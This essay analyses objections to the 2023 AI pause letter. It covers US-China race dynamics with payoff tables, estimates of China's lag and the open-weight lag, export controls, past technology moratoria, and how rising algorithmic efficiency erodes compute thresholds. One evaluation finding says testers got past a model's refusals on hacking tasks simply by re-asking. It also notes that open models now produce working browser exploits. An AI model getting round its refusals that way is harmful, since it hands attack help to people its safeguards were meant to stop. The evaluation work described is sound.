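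The signatories concede less about acting alone than some reports suggested. Axios wrote that they acknowledged that no individual laboratory could risk slowing down by itself. They actually wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration, which describes a strong incentive but does not say a halt is impossible. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted the response of Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, "It is their company. They could just stop." He was right up to a point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the hack had forced the company to pause its own model training, and Anthropic delayed a training run that November. Anthropic had already admitted in June that one laboratory could pause immediately, but objected that doing so would mostly change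 who was in front.

A joint pause needs all the leading developers, and one was largely absent from the list. thezvi described SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, as the only "conspicuously missing" developer. Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

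## The objection that China would gain

Four of the seven columnists thought that if Washington had managed to stop every American AI laboratory for six months in April 2023, America would have been worse off than if it had done nothing, because Chinese laboratories would have carried on.

In UnHerd, Peter Franklin compared a pause to Roosevelt stopping work on the atom bomb in 1944 in the hope that Hitler and Stalin would stop too. Franklin argued that if Chinese laboratories built the successors to GPT-4, the West would have no hope of understanding those systems or managing their risks, so it had to keep "riding the tiger". The writer in The Spectator Australia, who began with Einstein's 1939 letter about the bomb, concluded that research moratoriums are never a good idea because people without the same "ethical or moral qualms" soon do the work instead.

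The history of the atomic bomb helps the columnists less than they seem to have thought. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, using a design its spies had taken from the Americans. A six-month halt in 1944 would have delayed the American bomb until early 1946, which might have mattered greatly in the war with Japan, but it would not have given a bomb to Hitler or Stalin.

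Tyler Cowen's warning about national security extended beyond China. In a passage from his Bloomberg column, which he reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023), he asked what Israel or Japan might do if their most important ally stopped work. He suggested they might build their own models, which would spread the technology to more countries. The general point is sound, because if five countries each have a 90% chance of keeping to a pause and decide independently, the chance that all five do is only 59%. But neither Israel nor Japan had a model close to GPT-4 in 2023, and six months is a short time to catch up.

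Cowen's other prediction, that a slowdown would drive talent out of American companies, seems weaker. A researcher who wanted to train something bigger than GPT-4 would have needed a laboratory that was ignoring the pause and had enough chips, and very few had enough in 2023. America has also lost much of its appeal to AI talent without a pause. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that migration of AI talent to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. More than 1,300 people at AI companies signed the 2026 statement asking for the means to slow down, so at least some of the staff Cowen worried about would probably have stayed through a joint slowdown.

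The Center for Data Innovation, an industry group whose backers included Google and Cisco, also warned against "allowing China to gain an advantage", according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'*. *No to the AI Pause*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, likened the advantage AI might give a country to the nuclear superiority that America briefly enjoyed in the late 1940s.

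All of these versions rest on the same premises:

- China would not stop.
- The American lead was short enough to lose in six months.
- The lead is worth having even if the systems are unsafe.

### Two payoff tables

A simple game shows where the two sides disagree. America and China each choose to pause or to race. Each cell below lists America's payoff first and China's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

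In the first table, racing alone brings the best result of all:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose America and China face a prisoner's dilemma. If China pauses, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. So America should race whatever China does, and China should reason the same way. Both end up with 1, although both would have got 3 by pausing together.

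The second table changes only the payoff for racing alone, from 4 to 2:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now America should race only if China does. If China pauses, America gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing, because being first to build a dangerous system is worth less than a world where nobody has built one yet. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game.

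Most of the letter's opponents assumed the first table. The Spectator's writer thought ChatGPT was just a tool, and so saw no danger that would offset the advantage of being ahead. Cowen expected a delay to accomplish very little. Daniel Castro, who ran the Center for Data Innovation, said the signatories had no evidence of an unprecedented existential risk. The signatories assumed the second table, because they thought the race itself was dangerous and asked for a pause that would "include all key actors". Franklin is harder to place. Someone that afraid of AI would presumably be glad to see both countries stop, so Franklin mostly disagreed with the signatories about whether China would stop.

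That question matters much more in the second table. Call the chance that China pauses p. America's expected payoffs are then:

pausing (both tables): 3p

racing (first table): 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

racing (second table): 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

In the first table, racing is always better by exactly one point, however much America trusts China. In the second, pausing is better once p is above one half. The exact cut-off depends on the invented numbers, but there will be one.

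Even in the first table, a joint pause that both sides can enforce gives each of them 3 instead of 1. The table is an argument against America stopping alone, which the signatories had not proposed. But they had no plan for bringing China in, so the columnists were right to treat a Western pause as the more likely outcome.

### How the letter's defenders replied

The Future of Life Institute replied in two sentences of its FAQ that nobody "wins" by developing powerful systems that may be uncontrollable, and that six months was "not long enough" for others to catch up. The second point disputes the value of zero assigned to pausing alone, since America would lose little by doing so if it were still ahead afterwards.

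The claim that nobody wins is stronger than the one in the second table. If losing control of an AI system would be equally bad for everyone, no matter who built it, then a country should hesitate to race even when its rival is racing, because a second racer makes disaster more likely. FLI did not argue, however, that America should stop alone.

In April 2023 the American journalist Robert Wright replied at more length in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*. He quoted a Microsoft executive who did not "believe for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had. Wright answered that China was already being cautious, and that fear of China was also a reason for America to be careful. He thought American society was more polarised and less stable than China's, and that rushed AI might throw it into chaos while China watched, staying slightly behind. He found this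 a more plausible way for America to lose than invasion or economic strangulation. This is a decent reply to people concerned mainly with national strength, but it depends on China waiting to see what happened, and Chinese companies were hurrying to copy ChatGPT.

Geoffrey Miller, an American psychologist who had signed the letter, objected to the argument on moral grounds. He wrote that Americans, about 4% of the world's people, were imposing the risk on the other 96% without their consent. He added that America had used the same excuse to build the atomic and hydrogen bombs, when its rivals were nowhere close. He was right about Germany and the atomic bomb but wrong about the hydrogen bomb, since the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test.

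Miller's 4% affects the calculation as well as the ethics. Let W be what a country gains from being first rather than second, D the loss if people lose control of AI, and r the probability that racing adds to that loss of control. Racing is worth it when:

W > r × D

If D is 50 times W, racing is worth it only if it adds less than two percentage points of risk. But a government that counts only American deaths puts D at about one twenty-fifth of its true value, so it will accept 25 times as much added risk as one that counts everyone's. With the same figures, it would race even if that added up to 50 percentage points of risk, which gives other countries a strong reason to want a say.

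Nobody has measured r, so it is still unclear whether the lead is worth having. President Trump stated the premise without qualification in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). FLI argues that there may be nothing to win. Either view could be right about a particular system, depending on whether its developers can control it, and OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it harder to assume that they can.

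### Whether China would have stopped

Chinese reactions to the letter were friendlier than the columnists expected. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI and its ethics, signed it. On 3 April 2023, the day Cowen's column appeared, the state-owned China Daily published a comment credited to Beijing News that took the opposite view to his. *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) argued that it was time to press "a suspension button" for giant AI systems, and that this was the only way to keep them from becoming uncontrollable.

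The China Daily piece and Yi Zeng's signature on the letter are weak evidence that Beijing would have agreed to a pause. Zeng signed as an individual. China Daily publishes in English for foreign readers, and China would obviously have benefited if the leading country stopped. Still, an editor who thought the party opposed a pause would probably not have run the piece.

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI that would have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a product to the public and to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Wright quoted the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who called the rules "much more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe is imagining" and doubted that there was a race.

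Klein was right about the draft rules but concluded too much from them. The final rules, in force from August 2023, were milder and exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model of any size, which the pause would have prohibited. Wright partly anticipated this, noting that the Chinese government might want to control research centrally rather than slow it. Censorship held Chinese laboratories back less than some Americans predicted. Weeks before the letter, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, had shared an article arguing that censorship could leave China "a pace behind the West".

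Nobody can know whether China would have paused if America had, because the US government never asked. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, more than a year after the letter.

Chinese officials have since become much more open about the danger. Nicolas Miailhe, a governance researcher interviewed in *If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity* (Zhang, 2026), noted that China's safety framework of September 2026 lists loss of control as a risk. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs,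 2026).

But the *Qiushi* essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Chinese companies are not behaving as if a halt were coming. jacquesthibs also reported that Zhipu, a leading Chinese laboratory, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". So as far as anyone can tell, the premise that China would not stop on its own has held up, but there is much less evidence that it would refuse a joint slowdown.

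The plainest refusal to slow down came from Washington in September 2026, when Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot", in remarks reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A Chinese columnist could have used his remarks to argue against a Chinese pause. Trump wanted to keep racing because America's lead was so large, whereas the American columnists had wanted to because America might lose it. If a large lead and a threatened one are both reasons to race, the case for racing does not really depend on the size of the lead.

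His position was not entirely fixed. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the two countries had agreed on a formal AI dialogue that same day. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "some joint guardrails". The term is vague, and China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

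### The size of the American lead

Estimates in 2023 mostly supported FLI. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), by the Chinese technology policy specialists Toner, Xiao and Ding, reported that Chinese researchers considered their country's language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones. It added that Chinese laboratories depended heavily on copying and adjusting research published abroad. If American progress slowed, Chinese progress would probably slow too.

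Two or three years turned out to be an overestimate of China's lag. Epoch AI reviewed models released from 2023 to the end of 2025 and found that every frontier model was American. Chinese developers reached the same level seven months later on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap was probably around the time of GPT-4, when the difference in test scores was also much larger.

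How much of such a lead would a lone six-month pause use up? That depends on how fast the rival moves while the leader stands still. If L is the lead in months and s is the rival's speed during the pause, as a share of its normal speed, then:

lead after the pause = L − 6s

| Lead before the pause | Left if the rival keeps its full speed (s = 1) | Left if it slows to half (s = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 21 months |
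| 14 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 4 months | 2 months behind | 1 month |

This slightly exaggerates how far the pause would have set American laboratories back, because they could have continued research during it and resumed with better methods. On either of the larger figures, FLI was right that six months was too short for China to catch up, so the pause would not have caused the loss that Franklin and Cowen feared. A pause that politicians extended for years, as Cowen also feared, might have caused it.

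The United States did not pause, but its lead over China still shrank. By 2026 the best evidence suggested a lead of four to eight months. The eight-month estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had examined, and found it about as good as GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

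The difference is mostly one of which tests to use. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that developers could not have trained on. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private programming test it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI combined the results with a model from exam research, in which the chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the solver's ability (θ) and the task's difficulty (δ):

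probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so if DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

The much-quoted percentage gaps between American and Chinese models are misleading, because the gap on a test has to be small when both countries' models get nearly full marks. The Next Web reported from the Stanford index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026. These figures are good evidence that the gap is narrowing, but they cannot be converted into a number of months by which China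 trails.

The shorter estimate comes from Epoch AI, which found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the tests, but an independent index also ranked Kimi K3 third, behind those two models.

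### Chips and export controls

America's advantage in chips is much larger than its advantage in models. Washington restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, five months before the letter, and has changed the rules several times since. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Nvidia would produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips.

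*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite photographs, then used the heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales and estimated that the site has about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The uncertainty is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

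Even so, 81,000 H100-equivalents running at a third of their maximum speed could repeat GPT-4's training run in about nine days, though Huawei's chips may not reach that speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about six weeks, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that. The chip shortage limits how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve, but it does not stop them from training a strong model while America pauses.

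Chinese companies also have access to more chips than those at sites in China. ServerNews' *China Gets Round US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026) cited an estimate that they would have the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 through foreign cloud services, about 12 times the capacity at Horinger. The November 2026 rule targets this route by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

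Chinese laboratories also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committee was arguing for tougher rules, so it had reason to stress this. If it is even partly right, an American pause would slow a laboratory that relies on distillation once it had learned what it could from existing models, which is the slipstream argument again. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the combined restrictions could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

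The columnists treated racing as the way to keep a lead, but export controls can also protect one, and a government can restrict chip sales while its own laboratories pause. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for a joint pause that it could check, though it would have to be careful how much it conceded. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

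### A lead of a few months

The objection to an American pause that China does not join is stronger today than it was in 2023. A six-month halt then would have left America ahead by every serious estimate. In 2026, if Chinese laboratories kept working at full speed, the same halt would leave America about two months ahead if CAISI's figure is right, or two months behind if the true lead is four months. FLI's reply that six months is "not long enough" for China to catch up no longer works.

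The case against a joint pause has not grown in the same way. Now that the two countries are so close in AI, each has more reason to fear what the other might build, and a deal between them would cover nearly every frontier developer. Both are also more tempted to cheat, because a few months of secret training could be enough to take the lead, so verification matters more than it did when America was a year ahead.

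## The objection that the technology would spread anyway

A pause that included China could still fail if AI had already spread too far for anyone to hold back. Mark Sullivan thought it had. "The AI genie's already well out of the bottle and expanding," Sullivan wrote in the Fast Company Middle East article. Phrases like this can mean at least three things:

- Nobody can recall the AI systems that companies have already released.
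- Nobody can suppress the knowledge of how to build them.
- Somebody will build the next, stronger system whatever the leading laboratories do.

A pause on training could work without a recall of GPT-4, but not for long if a developer outside the pause was about to train GPT-4's successor.

OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-4 through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers build the model into their own apps, and Sullivan thought the danger might lie in those apps. Sullivan's article quotes Arvind Narayanan, who found it "just plain puzzling" that the moratorium did nothing about them. Sullivan considered it a bigger problem that open-source models had already made much of the research available to everyone.

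Peter Franklin wrote in UnHerd that there was "no avoiding" AI, so the West had better be the one to build the next system. He also granted that the signatories "don't pretend that AI can be uninvented". Both sides therefore expected AI to stay, but disagreed about who would build the stronger versions and when.

The broadest version of this objection is Tyler Cowen's essay "There Is No Turning Back on AI", which the Free Press published in the week that Geoffrey Hinton quit Google. Upcarta's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) lists the original blog post under 27 March, two days before the letter became news, so it was not a reply to the letter. The Free Press's editor introduced the essay as an argument that AI "cannot and will not be stopped", a stronger claim than Cowen made. Cowen argued that Americans had lived for decades in physical safety and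 without radical technological change, and that this was about to end anyway. In his view, people could not choose "ongoing stasis", so the remaining question was whether they would get some benefit in return for the disruption.

This is partly circular, because AI is the main reason he gave for expecting the stasis to end. Most of the essay is also advice to go ahead. He wrote that "We should take the plunge," which would be unnecessary advice if it were going to happen regardless. He claimed inevitability in only two remarks, that "we already have taken the plunge" and that he saw no prospect of international cooperation.

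Cowen compared AI to the printing press. So did Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who joked on Twitter about the Catholic Church calling for a six-month moratorium on movable type in 1440. By 1500, printers were working in more than 200 European towns. But a town workshop could afford a press, while the chips for GPT-4's training run cost about $250 million, so the comparison fits models that anyone can download much better than it fits GPT-4.

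### What the letter left alone

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute answered that the pause would not affect "systems that have already been placed in the market" and would apply only to frontier training runs by the largest developers. The claim about recall therefore doesn't count against the letter, which never asked for a recall. The claim was also only half true, because a company that sells access through an API keeps the model on its own servers and can switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models for several weeks in 2026. Narayanan's complaint still stands, but it is about whether a training pause addresses the right danger, and it gives no reason to think a pause is impossible.

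The same reply does not address the spread of knowledge. The signatories wanted research to continue, so laboratories and universities would have kept finding cheaper ways to train models, and publishing many of them, throughout the pause. The reply also leaves open the possibility that others would build the next system, because a "very small pool of actors" can grow. FLI said that six months was too short for others to catch up, but this addresses the problem only for those six months.

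Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the letter, gave Sullivan a different reply. "Is it too late to do something about climate?" he asked, adding that the longer people wait, the harder it gets and the greater the damage. The comparison is imperfect because every tonne of carbon dioxide a country avoids emitting reduces warming a little, whatever other countries do. If a single developer could cause a catastrophe with AI, restraint by all the others would only delay it. But the letter mostly asked for more time, so the objection that the technology would spread eventually does not rebut it.

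Another signatory, an AI researcher who had worked at Google, wrote in The Conversation that people can steer the technology "rather than assume it has a life of its own". This was a good answer in the spring of 2023, when only OpenAI, Google and a few other companies had enough chips to build GPT-4's successor. If the managers of each company kept going because they expected the others to, the prediction that "somebody" would build it came true only because they all believed it.

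The technology journalist Casey Newton supported the pause despite knowing that AI was already spreading. In Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, Newton mentioned that one of Meta's language models had leaked and someone had run it on a laptop, and asked whether the law should allow models as big as GPT-4 to run on laptops. Newton still called the pause a "minor request", arguing that several months without larger models would let people see how GPT-4 and its rivals were affecting the world.

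### Technologies that people did stop

"Society has hit pause on other technologies," the Future of Life Institute wrote in the letter. It named four examples without giving their histories, and the FAQ added the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. The cases differ a great deal:

| Precedent | What stopped | Who stopped it | For how long | Cost, profit and number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
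| Recombinant DNA | Some gene-splicing experiments | Biologists, then their public funders | About seven months, followed by rules | Cheap, no industry yet, relatively few laboratories |
| Gain-of-function research | Experiments that could make flu and some other viruses more dangerous | Flu researchers in 2012, the US government in 2014 | One year, then three years | Fairly cheap, little profit, few specialised laboratories |
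| Human cloning | Cloning to produce a child | National laws and limits on funding | Since the late 1990s | Affordable, little demand, many capable laboratories |
| Human germline modification | Births from genetically edited embryos | National laws and scientific bodies | Decades, with one known breach | Cheap since 2012, some possible profit, many capable laboratories |
| Eugenics | Compulsory sterilisation | Legislatures and courts | Most programmes had ended by the late 1970s | Cheap, no commercial profit, run by governments |

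The 1974 halt on some recombinant DNA experiments is the precedent closest in form to the pause letter. That July, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking other scientists to put off certain experiments, such as splicing genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. A conference the following February replaced the halt with rules that matched the precautions to the risk. But the halt came before there was any money in the technique. Genentech, which turned gene splicing into a business, opened in 1976.

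Two pauses in gain-of-function research partly support Cowen's fear that a short pause would not stay short. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and it lasted a year. The American government's pause lasted from October 2014 to December 2017, but it covered only research the government funded, and officials exempted several projects. In both cases, though, the work resumed under new rules.

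Human cloning is the best evidence against the idea that somebody will always go ahead with a technology. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child, though the United States never passed a federal ban. The knowledge still spread, and researchers in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, while Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. But there is no credible evidence that anyone has produced a cloned child.

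In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, three years after an international summit of scientists had called such germline modification irresponsible. Opponents of the letter who expected Chinese researchers to ignore Western scruples could point to him. But a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other scientist is known to have repeated the experiment. That restraint may be weakening, since a few American start-ups raised money in 2025 for research on embryo editing.

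Eugenics is a poor precedent. It was more a policy than a technology, and it ended only after American states had sterilised more than 60,000 people and Nazi Germany about 400,000. Its abandonment after decades is little evidence that people can hold back something new.

So people can sometimes stop a technology, but none of these cases looks much like AI. Thousands of laboratories could have afforded to try cloning or embryo editing, and the bans held mainly because very few people wanted to. In 2023, many people wanted to build the next AI system, but few could afford to. Niall Ferguson's comparison with nuclear weapons fits better in this respect, because few countries can make the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb requires. But unlike enriching uranium, building an AI system of a given capability becomes several times cheaper every year.

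### The LLaMA leak and the models that followed

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered it to researchers who applied for access. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, about a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the model. The pause letter, which became news less than four weeks after that, included a proposal for a system to track leaks.

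After the leak, Meta could not get LLaMA back. But a pause would not have prevented the leak, and LLaMA was nowhere near GPT-4. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

This is roughly a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4, so the model that had leaked by March 2023 was far weaker than the ones the signatories wanted to stop.

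Time reported Epoch AI's finding that the first open-weight model to match GPT-4's original version was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4. Training it on more than 15 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. A pause on training runs larger than GPT-4's would have covered it, had the pause still been in force. Know-how alone had not been enough to spread GPT-4's abilities. They became openly available because one of the world's richest companies paid for an even larger training run and gave away the result.

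The gap was even wider counting from the end of training, which is what a training pause would affect. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. That would put Llama 3.1 almost two years behind.

Since then open-weight developers have caught up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each period. They found that the time roughly halved with each period. Open models took 8.5 months in the period of "reasoning" models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In the current period of AI agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and Cloutier and colleagues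 chose the models and benchmarks themselves. They also admit they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

The newest estimate is from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. By December it was 93 days behind the frontier, because no stronger open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

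Other estimates of the lag are longer. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, since developers cannot have trained on those tests. Most of the 2026 estimates fall between three and eight months.

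How much this matters depends on what the models can do. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured their hacking ability. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused to help with smaller hacking tasks, but AISI got round this just by asking again.

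In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Later that month Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model could respond to such misuse by blocking the customer or withdrawing the model, but Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, can't do either once someone has a copy.

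These lags also change what a pause would do. In 2023, a six-month halt would have ended about ten months before any open-weight model matched GPT-4. In 2026, open-weight developers would probably catch up with the paused frontier during a six-month halt or soon after. Passing it would be harder, because so far they have mostly worked out and copied the leaders' newest methods. But if they did pass it, nobody could withdraw the world's most dangerous model. An effective pause would therefore have to include open-weight developers, which the letter's phrase "all key actors" at least allows for.

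### What rising efficiency does to a pause

The claim that nobody can suppress the know-how is strongest when it concerns algorithmic efficiency, because each improvement lets a developer with fewer chips build the same thing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast efficiency rises. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

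C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, they looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute, so the differences in their scores give k, which averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

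e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

For a run the size of GPT-4's, which needed about 25,000 chips for 84 days, the number of chips needed t years later to reach the same capability in the same time is:

chips = 25,000 ÷ 6ᵗ

After two years that is 25,000 ÷ 36, or about 700 chips.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three generations give separate estimates of five, four and 20 times a year, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at one to 50. Both ends of the range seem unlikely, but the choice makes a large difference over several years:

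| Time since the original run | Chips needed at 4× a year | Chips needed at 6× a year | Chips needed at 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12,500 | 10,200 | 5,600 |
| 1 year | 6,250 | 4,200 | 1,250 |
| 2 years | 1,560 | 690 | 63 |
| 3 years | 390 | 116 | 3 |

This objection is fairly weak against a six-month pause. Even if the computing power needed to match GPT-4 fell 20-fold a year, matching it at the end of the pause would take 5,600 chips, worth about $56 million at 2023 prices. More companies could afford that than could afford the original hardware, but it would still be too expensive for almost everyone.

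The objection is much stronger against a long pause. By the sixfold estimate, 700 chips would be enough after two years. They would cost about $7 million and use around half a megawatt, which a good university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could manage. The number of developers to watch would grow from a handful to thousands.

The letter's terms cover only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so matching GPT-4 would still be legal. But on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the frontier has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone account for about 0.3 of that. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so at 0.3 units a year, developers who never exceeded GPT-4's compute would reach GPT-5's score in about three and a half years. By then, anyone still allowed to use 25,000 chips would get as much from them as from 900,000 in 2023.

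The real record is at least as bad for a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. It scores 148 on Epoch's capability index, against 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. So less than three years after the letter, a developer had come close to GPT-5's score while staying well below the proposed limit.

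A real pause might have slowed this down. Researchers test many new methods in large experiments, and they learn some things only by training the biggest models. Developers who rely on distillation would also have had no stronger models to learn from. The sixfold rate comes from a period of racing, so it is probably too high for a scenario in which the leaders had stopped. But the rate would have to be far lower for a pause of many years to work. Even at twofold a year, the number of chips needed would fall from 25,000 to about 800 after five years.

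Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. To keep up with a sixfold annual improvement, they would have to cut it from 2 × 10²⁵ operations to about 5.6 × 10²³ after two years. That is almost exactly the amount used in the largest LLaMA run, which Meta completed in about three weeks on 2,048 chips. Regulators could also restrict the research itself, which the signatories had said they did not want. Either way, a rule meant for a few companies would cover much of the field, bringing it much closer to the general opposition to progress that Bloomberg's editors feared.

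## The objection that six months would change little

A long pause is hard to maintain as algorithms improve, but a short one may not be worth the trouble. The Bloomberg Opinion editors thought six months "probably wouldn't do much to halt advances in AI". Cowen had written three days earlier that "a delay would accomplish very little".

Cowen did expect a pause to have a large effect on small companies. In a passage he reposted on Marginal Revolution, he argued that a six-month suspension would damage a small company with an unfinished experiment and "serve to entrench the incumbents". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a pause would change "very little", and the effect would probably have been the opposite. A small company "nowhere close" to an effective product was not about to train something more powerful than GPT-4, which took about $250 million worth of chips, so it could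 have kept working while the leaders paused. Cowen also joked that the letter's supporters might have argued better with more time, "say, another six months?", which seems to assume that six months is long enough for useful thinking.

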